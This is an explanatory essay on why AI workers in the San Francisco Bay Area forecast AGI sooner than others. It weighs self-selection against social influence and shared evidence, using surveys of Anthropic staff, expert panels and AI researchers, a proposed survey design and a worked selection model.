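# Selection or Social Influence: Why AI Workers in San Francisco Expect AGI Soon

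## The belief, the place and the competing explanations

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Many people who build AI in the San Francisco Bay Area expect it within a few years, sooner than most other forecasters do. Part of that difference may come from selection, meaning that people who already hold a belief are more likely to move to a place, find work there or stay. Part may come from social influence, also called contagion, in which people's beliefs change because of what those around them say, do or reward. Nobody appears to have measured how large each part is. The evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from people in the Bay Area AI community.

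### Timelines, long and short

A timeline is a person's forecast of when AGI, or some stated milestone near it, will arrive. A careful timeline spreads probability over many years. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many readers in the AI world, does this for the gap between two milestones. The first is AI that can handle nine in ten knowledge-work jobs, and the second is AI that clearly outclasses the most brilliant people in nine fields out of ten. The essay gives a 25% chance that the gap will be less than one year, a 50% chance that it will be less than four, and a 75% chance that it will be less than ten. People who give a single year usually mean the median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Some mean the most likely year, which can fall well before the median.

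The milestone someone is predicting matters as much as the year they give. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every mental task, is a more demanding milestone than AGI. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, is a process that might lead to either. People mix up the three in conversation, and even in surveys a change of wording can shift the median answer by decades.

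A short timeline is a forecast that AGI will probably arrive within about ten years. The cut-off is a convention, and by late 2026 it no longer separated many people in the Bay Area. In October a few hundred researchers, lab executives, activists, funders and journalists met in Berkeley for The Curve, an annual conference on AI. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre on technology policy, as saying "Long timelines aren't what they used to be." Her forecast for what she called minimum viable superintelligence was "soon", maybe five to ten years. Many others there had shorter timelines, and one panel took as its premise that clearly superhuman AI would be in use by the third quarter of 2027. Toner's forecast was therefore fairly cautious at the conference, although it counts as short by the ten-year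 convention. But a conference on AI and its dangers is a poor sample of AI workers, since someone who expects nothing dramatic has little reason to attend.

A month later, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) described the wider belief in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He wrote that many people in AI, AI safety, and the rationalist and effective altruist movements (overlapping communities concerned with clear reasoning and doing the most good, respectively) have "coalesced" around three expectations: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, superintelligence will follow quickly, and it will transform the world very soon after that.

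### Why the Bay Area

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, Google's are a short drive south, and several of the oldest AI safety organisations are across the bay in Berkeley. Investors are nearby too. AI companies raised $211 billion in 2025, and 60% of it, or roughly $127 billion, went to the Bay Area, according to Çelebi (2026) in *Global AI funding hits $211 billion in 2025*. Site Selection's breakdown of PitchBook's list of the 500 most highly valued AI companies puts 70 in San Francisco, 44 in New York and 19 in London. Another 52 are in nearby Palo Alto, Mountain View, San Jose and Santa Clara, so these four cities and San Francisco together have nearly a quarter of the companies on the list.

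The blog Noahpinion describes a fairly small subculture of young people in San Francisco and on the peninsula to its south who cluster around the AI industry and often live in group houses, large shared homes where they also hold parties and debates. People in this subculture can hear about AI progress both at work and at home.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, calls the local outlook the "San Francisco Consensus". Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarises the December 2025 essay in which Schmidt described it. According to Schmidt, most leaders of AI development believe that ever-larger models will keep bringing rapid progress, expect unprecedented benefits, and have shortened their timelines, with many now expecting superintelligence within two to five years. Schmidt places himself slightly outside the group. At a Harvard talk that month, reported by The Sociable, he said that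 the San Francisco forecast for recursive self-improvement was two years and that his own was four. On a podcast transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that everyone in San Francisco believes in the consensus, then corrected himself to "everyone I know, anyway". The people a former head of Google knows are not a random sample of the city. The journalist Jasmine Sun, interviewed by Qureshi (2026), has found many factions and subcultures in San Francisco's AI scene, which is a reason not to assume that everyone in it agrees.

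### One engineer, four explanations

A hypothetical engineer worked on machine learning in Toronto, then took a job at an AI lab in San Francisco and moved into a group house. At the end of 2026, she expects AGI in 2029. Four explanations could account for her forecast.

She may have expected AGI soon before she left Toronto. If so, her move took one short timeline out of Toronto's average and added it to San Francisco's, and enough such moves would open a gap between the cities without anyone revising a forecast. Selection can happen when people decide to move, when labs hire and when workers leave. Someone who expects AGI in three years has a strong reason to go where people are building it, whether to profit from it or to make it safer, while someone who expects it in fifty has less reason to pay San Francisco rents. A lab that announces AGI as its goal will draw applicants who think the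 goal is reachable, and its interviewers may prefer them. Workers who never come to expect AGI soon may go home after two years, and later surveys of San Francisco's AI workers will not include them.

Resignations can also reduce the number of people at an AI company who expect AGI soon, though not necessarily the number in the region. For example, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of work there and at OpenAI. In his announcement, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

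Alternatively, the engineer may have picked up the belief from colleagues. Suppose she arrived with a median forecast of 2045 and moved it to 2029 after a year of lunches and house parties. Her colleagues may have influenced her partly through argument, such as by pointing out a trend she had overlooked. They may also have influenced her partly through social pressure, meaning rewards for agreement and penalties for dissent that change what people say or believe without adding any evidence. Pressure can change the forecast she states, which is all a survey records, without changing her private one.

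A third possibility is that she saw better evidence at work. Shared evidence means facts about AI that people in one place or company all see, and that would change their beliefs even if they never talked. An engineer at a lab may use a model months before its release and watch it take over tasks that filled her week the year before. She could have revised her forecast alone in her office, and a stranger in the next office could have done the same. Their forecasts would then change together without either person influencing the other.

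Finally, she may have updated on public news. Williams points to two developments. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled every three to four months since 2024, and in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with the company's Claude model. She could have read about both in Toronto, and officials in Washington could have read about them too. That same month, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of a government technology news site that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year. News that moves everyone equally cannot produce a gap between cities. But it can easily mislead someone who looks only at the engineer's history, because her forecast would have shortened between 2024 and 2026 wherever she lived.

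The place effect is the change in her belief caused by living and working in the Bay Area, that is, the difference between her forecast now and the one she would hold today had she stayed in Toronto. It includes social influence and the evidence she sees only because she works there, but not what she believed on arrival or what she would have learned from the news at home. Astral Codex Ten's *The Foothills Of Bay Area House Party* treats the idea as comedy, with the advice that people should try several cities before they settle, to learn "their differing psychological effects".

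Selection and influence can be hard to separate. The engineer may have spent years in Toronto reading forums and listening to podcasts that Bay Area people run. If these persuaded her that AGI was coming soon and she then moved, a comparison of her beliefs before and after the move would count her as a case of selection, even though she got the belief from the community she later joined.

### Why the gap alone cannot decide

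Three ideas from statistics explain why it is hard to choose among these explanations. The first is confounding, which occurs when a third factor affects two variables, so that their association misstates the effect of one on the other. AI workers in San Francisco tend to expect AGI sooner than those elsewhere, but an early fascination with AI could lead a person both to move there and to expect AGI soon. The raw gap between the cities would then overstate San Francisco's effect on people's beliefs.

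Homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, causes the same problem on a smaller scale. The engineer chose her housemates partly because they liked to talk about AI. If everyone in the house later expects AGI in 2029, they may have persuaded one another, or the house may have filled with people who would have reached that view anyway. A researcher who has measured the trait that brought them together can compare people who are similar in that trait. When she hasn't measured it, because it is something like a readiness to believe that a trend will continue, the problem is called latent homophily.

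Identification concerns whether the available kind of data, even in unlimited quantity, could determine the size of an effect. A survey that got an honest answer from every AI worker in Toronto and San Francisco on the same day would measure the gap between the two cities exactly. But it would not show what the San Francisco respondents believed before they came, and their answers could be the same whether they all arrived convinced or all became convinced in their first year. A different kind of data might help, such as data from a mover design, which follows people before and after they relocate and compares them with similar people who stay.

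### Who stresses which explanation

Critics who speak of an echo chamber emphasize social influence. Crooked Timber's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023) examined what AI safety funders were paying for, from research to fellowships and community-building, and found "a tightly networked series of communities". A report by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, scored 384 US regions on AI research and business and, according to *AI Hubs Are Few and Far Between*, warned that concentrating the industry in so few cities risks group-think. Wladawsky-Berger quotes the editors of the volume that carried Schmidt's essay complaining that debates about AI's future unfold "within communities of like-minded people". These are reasonable grounds for suspecting social influence, but they describe only who is connected to or located near whom, which homophily would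 also produce. None of them documents a person changing her mind. The Crooked Timber essay even begins its account of the network with online forums and career advice, which can reach a reader in any city.

Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, found it hard to imagine that self-selection played no part in AGI researchers' optimism, but she also listed real expertise and overconfidence about one's own project as possible explanations. Overconfidence should be considered in San Francisco too. An engineer who takes a job at a lab could come to expect AGI sooner because the project is now hers, even if no colleague persuades her and she sees no new evidence. That change would count towards the place effect.

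Insiders tend to say that they see more. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2025, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, that the company was "confident that we know how to build AGI", but he has an obvious commercial interest in saying so. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who does not share the conclusion, is a more useful witness. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) wrote after a week in San Francisco that he had often been surprised to hear top industry researchers predict that AI would be better than them at their jobs in a few years. He attributed this to their watching the models improve enormously at engineering and infrastructure work. He agrees that the models are improving in this way and expects them to be superhuman within a few years at engineering large computing clusters, but he doubts that this will make them "dramatically different in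 nature". His case suggests that shared evidence rarely determines a forecast by itself, because people must still decide how far to extend the trend, and prior belief and the opinion of colleagues can influence that decision.

Other insiders dissent as well. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who helped lead OpenAI in its early years, put AGI about a decade away, and Fortune (2025) reported an immediate reaction across the tech community. Dan Schwarz, of the forecasting company FutureSearch, quotes Karpathy as saying his timelines were 5 to 10 times as pessimistic as those at "your neighborhood SF AI house party". Taken literally, that means people at the party expected AGI in one or two years. The remark was partly a joke, but Karpathy's view shows that a person can spend years close to the evidence and to San Francisco's AI social scene and still expect AGI to take longer.

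Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible", while he hears the same people express fear. If he is right, some of the pressure on insiders discourages alarming forecasts, at least in public. People elsewhere also have reasons to avoid sounding like cranks, so the longer timelines outside the Bay Area are not a neutral baseline.

### Causes, truth and shares

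The cause of a belief does not decide whether it is true. The engineer's 2029 date could be right even if he copied it from a housemate, or wrong even if he worked it out from months of internal test results. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, holds that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. Williams is sceptical about speed and scale but thinks an honest sceptic must accept that the believers might be right. Settling that disagreement requires evidence of what AI systems can and cannot do, which a history of who talked to whom in Berkeley cannot provide. The cause does affect how much weight an outsider should give to agreement among believers. A hundred engineers who expect AGI by 2029 should count for more if they reached that date from separate evidence than if they took it from the same admired colleague.

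The explanations are also compatible with one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average AI worker in San Francisco has a median AGI forecast ten years earlier than the average AI worker in Toronto. Six of those years might come from beliefs workers held before they arrived, three from the influence of colleagues and one from evidence inside the labs. Public news might have shortened timelines equally in both cities and so added nothing to the gap. The question is then how much each explanation contributes. The contributions may be hard to separate, because a newcomer who is already half convinced may be the easiest to convince fully. Part of the gap would then exist only because selection and influence both affected the same person, and an analyst could attribute that part to either.

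## How large the gap is and what the surveys leave out

The ten-year figure in that example is invented, and a real one is hard to find. Researchers have compared one AI company's staff with the public, AI experts with skilled forecasters, and Bay Area residents with other Californians. Each comparison is relevant to the gap between AI workers in San Francisco and those elsewhere, but none measures it.

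### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its own staff and 10,980 US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by then. A Korean summary of the report and its appendix, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), reports that staff on average expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work, while employed adults expected 28%.

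The discovery question was one of eight about when AI would match a skilled professional at some task, starting with everyday emails. It concerned only what would be technically possible, not whether employers would use AI that way. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, so they disagreed mostly about how much it will improve by 2030. They also differed on how much time AI saves. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. Sacher and colleagues interpret the gap mainly as a difference in people's experience of AI.

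The gap of 52 percentage points is too large to be a product of survey method, but the method does affect its exact size. The pollster Morning Consult recruited the public from an online panel that people choose to join, and weighted the answers to match the US adult population. The staff survey was an unweighted internal poll covering every department. Half of the public respondents answered about 2027 instead of 2030, so the finding that 39% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 comes from roughly half the sample. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", and the analysis excluded them. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. Counting the public's "don't knows" in the total would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34% and widen the gap.

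Morning Consult asked 7,613 US adults the same questions in late September, and the 39% had risen to 44%. That five-point rise is only a tenth of the gap with Anthropic's staff, but it happened in about a month. A researcher who surveyed San Francisco in August and Toronto in October could mistake a change over time for a difference between cities.

Sacher and colleagues also used an economic model to calculate the growth in 2030 that each person's answers implied. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for Anthropic's staff. The public wasn't dismissive of AI either, since the US economy grew by only 2.2% in 2025. Beliefs about time savings contributed more to the difference between the two groups than anything else, so an explanation of why the staff expect so much from AI has to account for those beliefs as well as an early date for some milestone.

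The surveys don't show how much of the gap is due to San Francisco, because Anthropic's staff do not all live in the Bay Area and differ from the average American in many other ways. *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relays a Business Insider article, mentions that staff have bigger budgets for AI tools and often get to try unreleased models, while more of the public do physical or service work. Within the survey, workers in repair, production and transport expected AI to take over the smallest share of their work by 2030, and people in technology, business and finance expected it to take over more. A truck driver in Ohio and a machine-learning engineer in San Francisco could therefore give very different answers for reasons unrelated to where they live. It would be fairer to compare Anthropic's engineers with engineers elsewhere, and its accountants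 with other accountants.

It would also help to have the staff's answers broken down by length of service, because many of the staff are new. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports a rough outside estimate, by the investor Paul Kedrosky, that the median employee has been there for about nine months. If that is right and the poll's respondents were typical, half of them had been at Anthropic for less than nine months. Even if every longer-serving respondent expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, at least 82% of the newer half must have expected one for the overall figure to reach 91%. The newer half cannot have got this belief from years of conversation at Anthropic. They may have adopted it within months of joining, or they may have arrived with it. Some may have picked it up at another AI company nearby, in which case the Bay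 Area could have influenced them before Anthropic hired them.

### What experts and superforecasters expect

The American public is a poor stand-in for AI workers in other cities. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a closer match, because it includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

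The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it happened at all.

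Experts gave a median probability of 80% that it will happen and a median year of 2050 if it does. Under the same condition, they gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

The panel's years are conditional, so they can't be compared directly with an unconditional forecast. A panelist whose answers match the expert medians gives the condition an 80% chance of holding and, if it holds, gives AGI a 50% chance by 2050, so her overall probability of AGI by 2050 is 40%. Her overall probability reaches 50% when her conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 on a straight line between her 50% in 2050 and her 75% in 2065. An engineer in Berkeley who says her median is 2031 normally attaches no such condition, so comparing her 2031 with the panel's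 2050 would make the gap look about seven years too small.

The panelists were also predicting what other panelists would agree on. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks experts will argue about it until 2045 should answer 2045. A footnote in the institute's article defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best human is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, but this definition does not require a majority of the panel to agree that it has happened.

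What people said at The Curve in October can be compared only roughly with the panel's forecasts. Helen Toner's five to ten years would mean 2031 to 2036, which is 14 to 19 years before the experts' conditional median. She was forecasting a form of superintelligence, so the difference might have been larger if she had answered the panel's question about AGI. On the other hand, the people at the conference were not a typical sample of Bay Area engineers. The two forecasts were also made five months apart, in a year when AI advanced quickly.

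In the same wave, panelists forecast the longest software task an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, nearly what the experts had forecast for December. Some panelists may have shortened their AGI timelines since then, which would narrow the gap with San Francisco unless people there shortened theirs by as much.

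The panel does show how the same people's views of AI change over time. In the first wave, in summer 2025, and again in the eighth, panelists rated how much AI will have affected society by 2040. On their scale, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is a development comparable to the rise of humans. A panelist could raise her rating without changing her AGI date, so this was not a timeline question. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the difference between the two groups' averages. These average changes were small, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Many people revise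 their forecasts substantially without moving to another city, and a study that surveyed movers repeatedly would have to account for those revisions.

### How wording and timing change the answer

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but the results are still a good guide to how much a survey's design can affect the timelines it produces.

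One group of respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence, which Grace and colleagues defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Another group forecast the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave that a 50% chance by 2116. The 69-year gap is odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The surrounding questions differed somewhat. Only the first group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the second group had already considered particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap.

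The form of the question also mattered. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first form and 34 with the second. Someone who asks for a guest's median at a San Francisco house party is using the first form, while a pollster who asks the public how likely AGI is by 2030 is using the second. Comparing their results could show a gap of many years between two groups with identical beliefs.

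The date of the survey also matters because forecasts can change quickly. When Grace and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2022, the 50% year for high-level machine intelligence was 2060. It then moved 13 years closer in little more than one year, after moving only one year, from 2061, in the previous six. The 2022 survey covered only two of the later survey's six publication venues, but researchers from the other four had similar opinions, so the wider sample probably does not explain the shift.

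The 2023 survey also checked for response bias, the distortion that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who ignore it. An AI researcher who thinks about AGI every day may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it than a colleague who finds the subject silly. Grace and colleagues compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is only partly reassuring, because if enthusiasts were more likely to answer in every group, the average forecast would be too early even though the groups' response rates could still match. An AI company could run the same check on its own staff by comparing response rates across departments, offices and hiring dates.

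### Two differences between places

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with one from North America. Regional differences like this can last for years without an obvious explanation, so early forecasts in San Francisco are not enough to show that the city caused them. The Asia–North America difference could come from what universities teach, how people interpret the question, or which students in each region go on to publish in AI.

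Grace and colleagues grouped respondents by where they had studied, which may not be where they lived. An engineer with an undergraduate degree from Beijing and a job in San Francisco would count as Asian. If Bay Area labs employ more people educated in Asia than Toronto labs do, the average timeline in the Bay Area could be shorter for that reason alone. A survey that compares cities should record where people studied.

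The Carnegie California AI Survey, from the summer of 2025, compares the Bay Area with the rest of California. Its respondents were ordinary residents of the state, few of whom build AI. *The Bay Area Stands Alone on AI* (Klaus and Baldassare, 2025) reports that more than half of employed Bay Area residents said AI had changed their career path or focus, or was making them consider its effect on their job prospects. Majorities elsewhere in California reported no such effect. Bay Area workers were also more likely to use AI daily and to say it had made them more productive.

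Bay Area residents were less likely than other Californians to think that AI would lead to fewer jobs. By contrast, most of Anthropic's staff expected US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, IT之家 reports, while most US workers expected it to stay at or below about 8%. The two surveys used different questions a year apart, so the contrast is weak evidence, but it is a reason to doubt that everyone who lives in the Bay Area absorbs the same outlook on AI. Whatever makes lab staff expect such high unemployment may be much weaker among people who live near the labs but don't work there.

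Klaus and Baldassare suggest that people's experience at work influences their wider views. That is plausible, but the regions also have different industries. A software worker in San Francisco and a screenwriter in Los Angeles have had very different experiences with AI, and would have even if they had swapped cities and kept their jobs.

### Employer, occupation and place

| Source | People compared | What they forecast or described | Why the difference is not the Bay Area gap |
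|---|---|---|---|
| Sacher and colleagues | Anthropic staff and US adults | What AI will be able to do by 2030 | Employer, occupation and access to AI differ as well as place |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, superforecasters and the public | When most of the panel will agree that AGI exists | The groups differ in expertise, not residence |
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers educated in Asia and in North America | When machines will do every task better and more cheaply | Place of study need not be place of work |
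| Klaus and Baldassare | Bay Area residents and other Californians | AI's effects on work, government and society | Most respondents do not work in AI |

Combining these surveys would not show how large the gap is. Subtracting Anthropic's figures from the panel's, for instance, would mix the difference between the two groups with the difference between forecasting a Nobel-level discovery and forecasting AGI.

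A survey that asked AI workers in two cities the same question could still mislead, because the cities have different mixes of jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of researchers at leading labs and 40% of other AI workers expect AGI by 2032, in both San Francisco and Toronto. Suppose also that lab researchers make up half of San Francisco's AI workforce and a tenth of Toronto's. Then 60% of AI workers in San Francisco and 44% in Toronto expect AGI by 2032, a gap of 16 points that comes entirely from the mix of jobs.

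### A survey that would measure the gap

A useful survey would ask AI workers in the Bay Area and several other cities the same question within the same two weeks. It could borrow the panel's definition of AGI but ask when such a system will exist rather than when experts will agree that it does. Respondents should be able to answer "never" or "after 2100", so that nobody has to give a date that assumes AGI will arrive. In each city, a random half of respondents could name the year by which AGI is 50% likely, and the other half could give the probability of AGI by fixed years. Each city would then have the same mix of question forms, and researchers could check whether the gap appears with both.

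Each respondent would report her home location, employer, job, where she studied, and when she joined her company and moved to the region. These details could identify some respondents, such as a company's only specialist of a certain kind in its Zurich office. An outside organisation should therefore collect the answers, use broad job categories and never give employers the individual records. Confidentiality matters more for AGI than for most workplace topics, because a lab's staff may feel that one answer is the loyal one.

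The researchers would also need a list of the people they want to reach. Conference papers list academics and some lab researchers, but not the many engineers who never publish. Staff lists from companies with offices in several cities would be better, and would also let the researchers compare response rates by office and job, as Grace and colleagues did for groups of researchers.

The main comparison would be between people who do the same job at the same company in different cities. For example, the analyst would compare a company's training researchers in San Francisco with its training researchers in London, and do the same for its salespeople. For each pairing *i*, let *S*ᵢ be the share in San Francisco who expect AGI by a given year, and *E*ᵢ the share elsewhere. The overall gap is the weighted sum Σ *w*ᵢ(*S*ᵢ − *E*ᵢ), where the weights *w*ᵢ add up to one and could reflect how many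 people do each job. In the invented example above, both differences are zero, so the 16-point gap disappears.

For a simple comparison of two cities, such a survey would need about 390 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten percentage points. This assumes the usual 5% risk of a false positive and opinion that is close to evenly split. Detecting a difference of five points would take about four times as many people. Few companies have that many AI researchers in a second city, so several would probably have to take part.

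The raw gap between cities would still be worth publishing alongside the matched one. Staff in a lab's London office may talk to their San Francisco colleagues every day and use the same unreleased models, so a comparison within the company could miss much of the Bay Area's influence. Moving to San Francisco may also be how someone gets a job at a lab. If the job then leads her to expect AGI sooner, comparing her only with people who have the same job elsewhere would miss part of the move's effect.

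## How selection alone can produce short timelines

People choose fields, employers and cities partly based on what they expect to happen. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes the best-known argument that such choices can shorten a group's timelines. The argument is about AI researchers everywhere, but the same reasoning applies to a city.

AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, assumes that a person's timeline depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as their general optimism and understanding of technological history. Optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field, and within it, those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on AGI. Experts will therefore tend to give earlier dates than random people with the same knowledge would, and AGI researchers will tend to give the earliest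 dates. Even if everyone were reasonable and their guesses were noisy but right on average, the field would expect AGI too soon if only those with the earliest guesses entered it. The argument applies only where forecasts rest on personal judgement rather than on a procedure that others can check, and AI Impacts thinks AI forecasts depend heavily on judgement.

The supporting data are old and sparse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, collected public predictions of human-level AI. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median years of 2033 for the 13 AGI researchers, 2051 for the 16 other AI researchers, 2031 for the 6 futurists and 2101 for the 6 other people. The gap between the two groups of researchers was 18 years at the median, about 5 years between their most optimistic members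 and at least 60 years between their least optimistic. Grace calculated that about 85% of the AGI researchers, or 11 of the 13, were more optimistic than the median AI researcher.

These people made their predictions over at least 12 years, so some of the differences may reflect when they spoke. A colleague of Grace's also sorted them into groups by hand, probably knowing some of their predictions already. However, a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, found little difference between computer scientists and other academics.

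AI Impacts concedes that expertise could explain the gap, because AGI researchers may know something that others don't. It therefore treats the gap of roughly two decades as a probable upper limit on the selection bias between the two groups. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of the field, still cites AI Impacts when it warns of selection effects, which suggests that better data are hard to find.

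### A gap without a change of mind

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. It assumes a worldwide pool of AI researchers whose median forecast is that AGI is 20 years away. Forecasts are lopsided, since none can be below zero years but some reach a hundred, so the example uses their natural logarithms. These follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, which means about two-thirds of the researchers expect AGI in 9 to 45 years.

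Each researcher also has some inclination to join the AI industry in San Francisco. It combines everything that might draw her there, from curiosity about AGI to a liking for fog, and it too follows a bell curve. The 5% with the strongest inclination move and everyone else stays put. Inclination has a correlation of 0.5 with short timelines, so people who expect AGI soon tend to be keener to move, with many exceptions. The movers' typical forecast then follows in four steps:

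1. The top 5% of a bell curve starts 1.64 standard deviations above the average, and the people in it are on average 2.06 standard deviations above. That is how strongly inclined the movers are.
2. Because the correlation is 0.5, their log forecasts are on average only half as far from the pool's average, or 1.03 standard deviations below it.
3. One standard deviation is 0.8, so their average log forecast is 1.03 × 0.8 ≈ 0.825 lower than the pool's.
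4. Converting back from logarithms multiplies the forecast by *e*^(−0.825) ≈ 0.44, and 0.44 × 20 ≈ 8.8 years.

The result is a geometric mean, which is the average of the logs converted back into years. With a correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.5, it would be about 12.2 years. The table shows the movers' typical forecast for other invented values.

| Correlation of inclination with short timelines | Top 20% move | Top 5% move | Top 1% move |
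|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.9 years | 17.0 years | 16.2 years |
| 0.3 | 14.3 years | 12.2 years | 10.5 years |
| 0.5 | 11.4 years | 8.8 years | 6.9 years |

If the correlation is 0.5 and 5% of the pool moves, about 57% of the movers expect AGI within ten years, compared with 19% of the original pool, even though nobody has revised a forecast. The stayers' typical forecast rises only to 20.9 years because so few people left. Persuasion after arrival could produce the same averages, and nobody seems to have measured the correlation on which the result depends.

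The movers still disagree a great deal. About two-thirds expect AGI in roughly 4 to 18 years, a range nearly as wide in proportion as the original one. If San Francisco's AI workers agreed closely on a date, selection on a general inclination to move could not explain that agreement. Employers would have to be choosing people for their forecasts, or the workers' forecasts would have to converge after they arrived.

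The example also helps explain why Grace could not find the cause of the AGI researchers' optimism in the shape of their predictions. She reasoned that the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, might cut every forecast by the same proportion, such as half, while selection would make the AGI researchers look like the optimistic end of the AI researchers. She concluded that the planning fallacy, selection and expertise would all produce similar graphs. In the invented pool, selection cuts forecasts by roughly the same proportion throughout, so the gap between movers and the pool widens from about 5 years near the optimistic end to 27 near the pessimistic end. The widening gap in MIRI's data is therefore not evidence for the planning fallacy over selection.

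### Applying and getting hired

The 5% in the example stands for a series of decisions. A researcher has to apply for a job, get an offer, accept it and stay, and her timeline can affect each step.

Some employers tell applicants what the team already believes. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote that people on Google DeepMind's AGI safety team are "bought into the idea that AGI might come soon" and that it could threaten humanity's existence. They ask candidates whose job history doesn't show an interest in extreme risks from AI to explain why they want to change direction. An engineer who expects AGI in 2070 would probably not apply. But the requirement is fairly loose, since someone who gives AGI a 15% chance within five years could agree that it might come soon, and Farquhar and Shah acknowledge significant disagreement within the team about details and plans.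 The team also recruits for San Francisco and London on the same terms. A filter like this would shorten timelines on the team in both cities, but would create a gap between the cities only if San Francisco had a larger share of such jobs.

OpenAI wants people who are "passionate about collaboratively building safe AGI", according to its *Interview guide*. Its undated *Core values* list begins with "AGI focus" and puts anything that doesn't help build AGI out of scope. Neither page mentions when AGI might arrive, but a person who thinks it is a century away is unlikely to feel much passion for building it.

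Anthropic's filter also applies to non-technical jobs. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company asks applicants for these jobs to have "a genuine interest in the mission." About half of its technical staff had no machine learning experience before they joined. AI Impacts pictured AGI researchers as a subset of AI researchers, but Anthropic can also hire from the much larger pool of people who have never worked in AI. If those who join are a smaller share of a larger pool, their beliefs may be more unusual, as in the right-hand column of the table.

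Every Anthropic candidate also has a culture interview. According to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026), an interviewer asked one applicant how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Another applicant wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had admitted they would not be happy, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". The question tests whether someone puts the mission before money, but it could also favour short timelines indirectly, because people who think AI may soon be dangerous enough to abandon can more easily take the scenario seriously. Two former employees told Axios that the question was not always part of the process, so it cannot have filtered the earliest staff.

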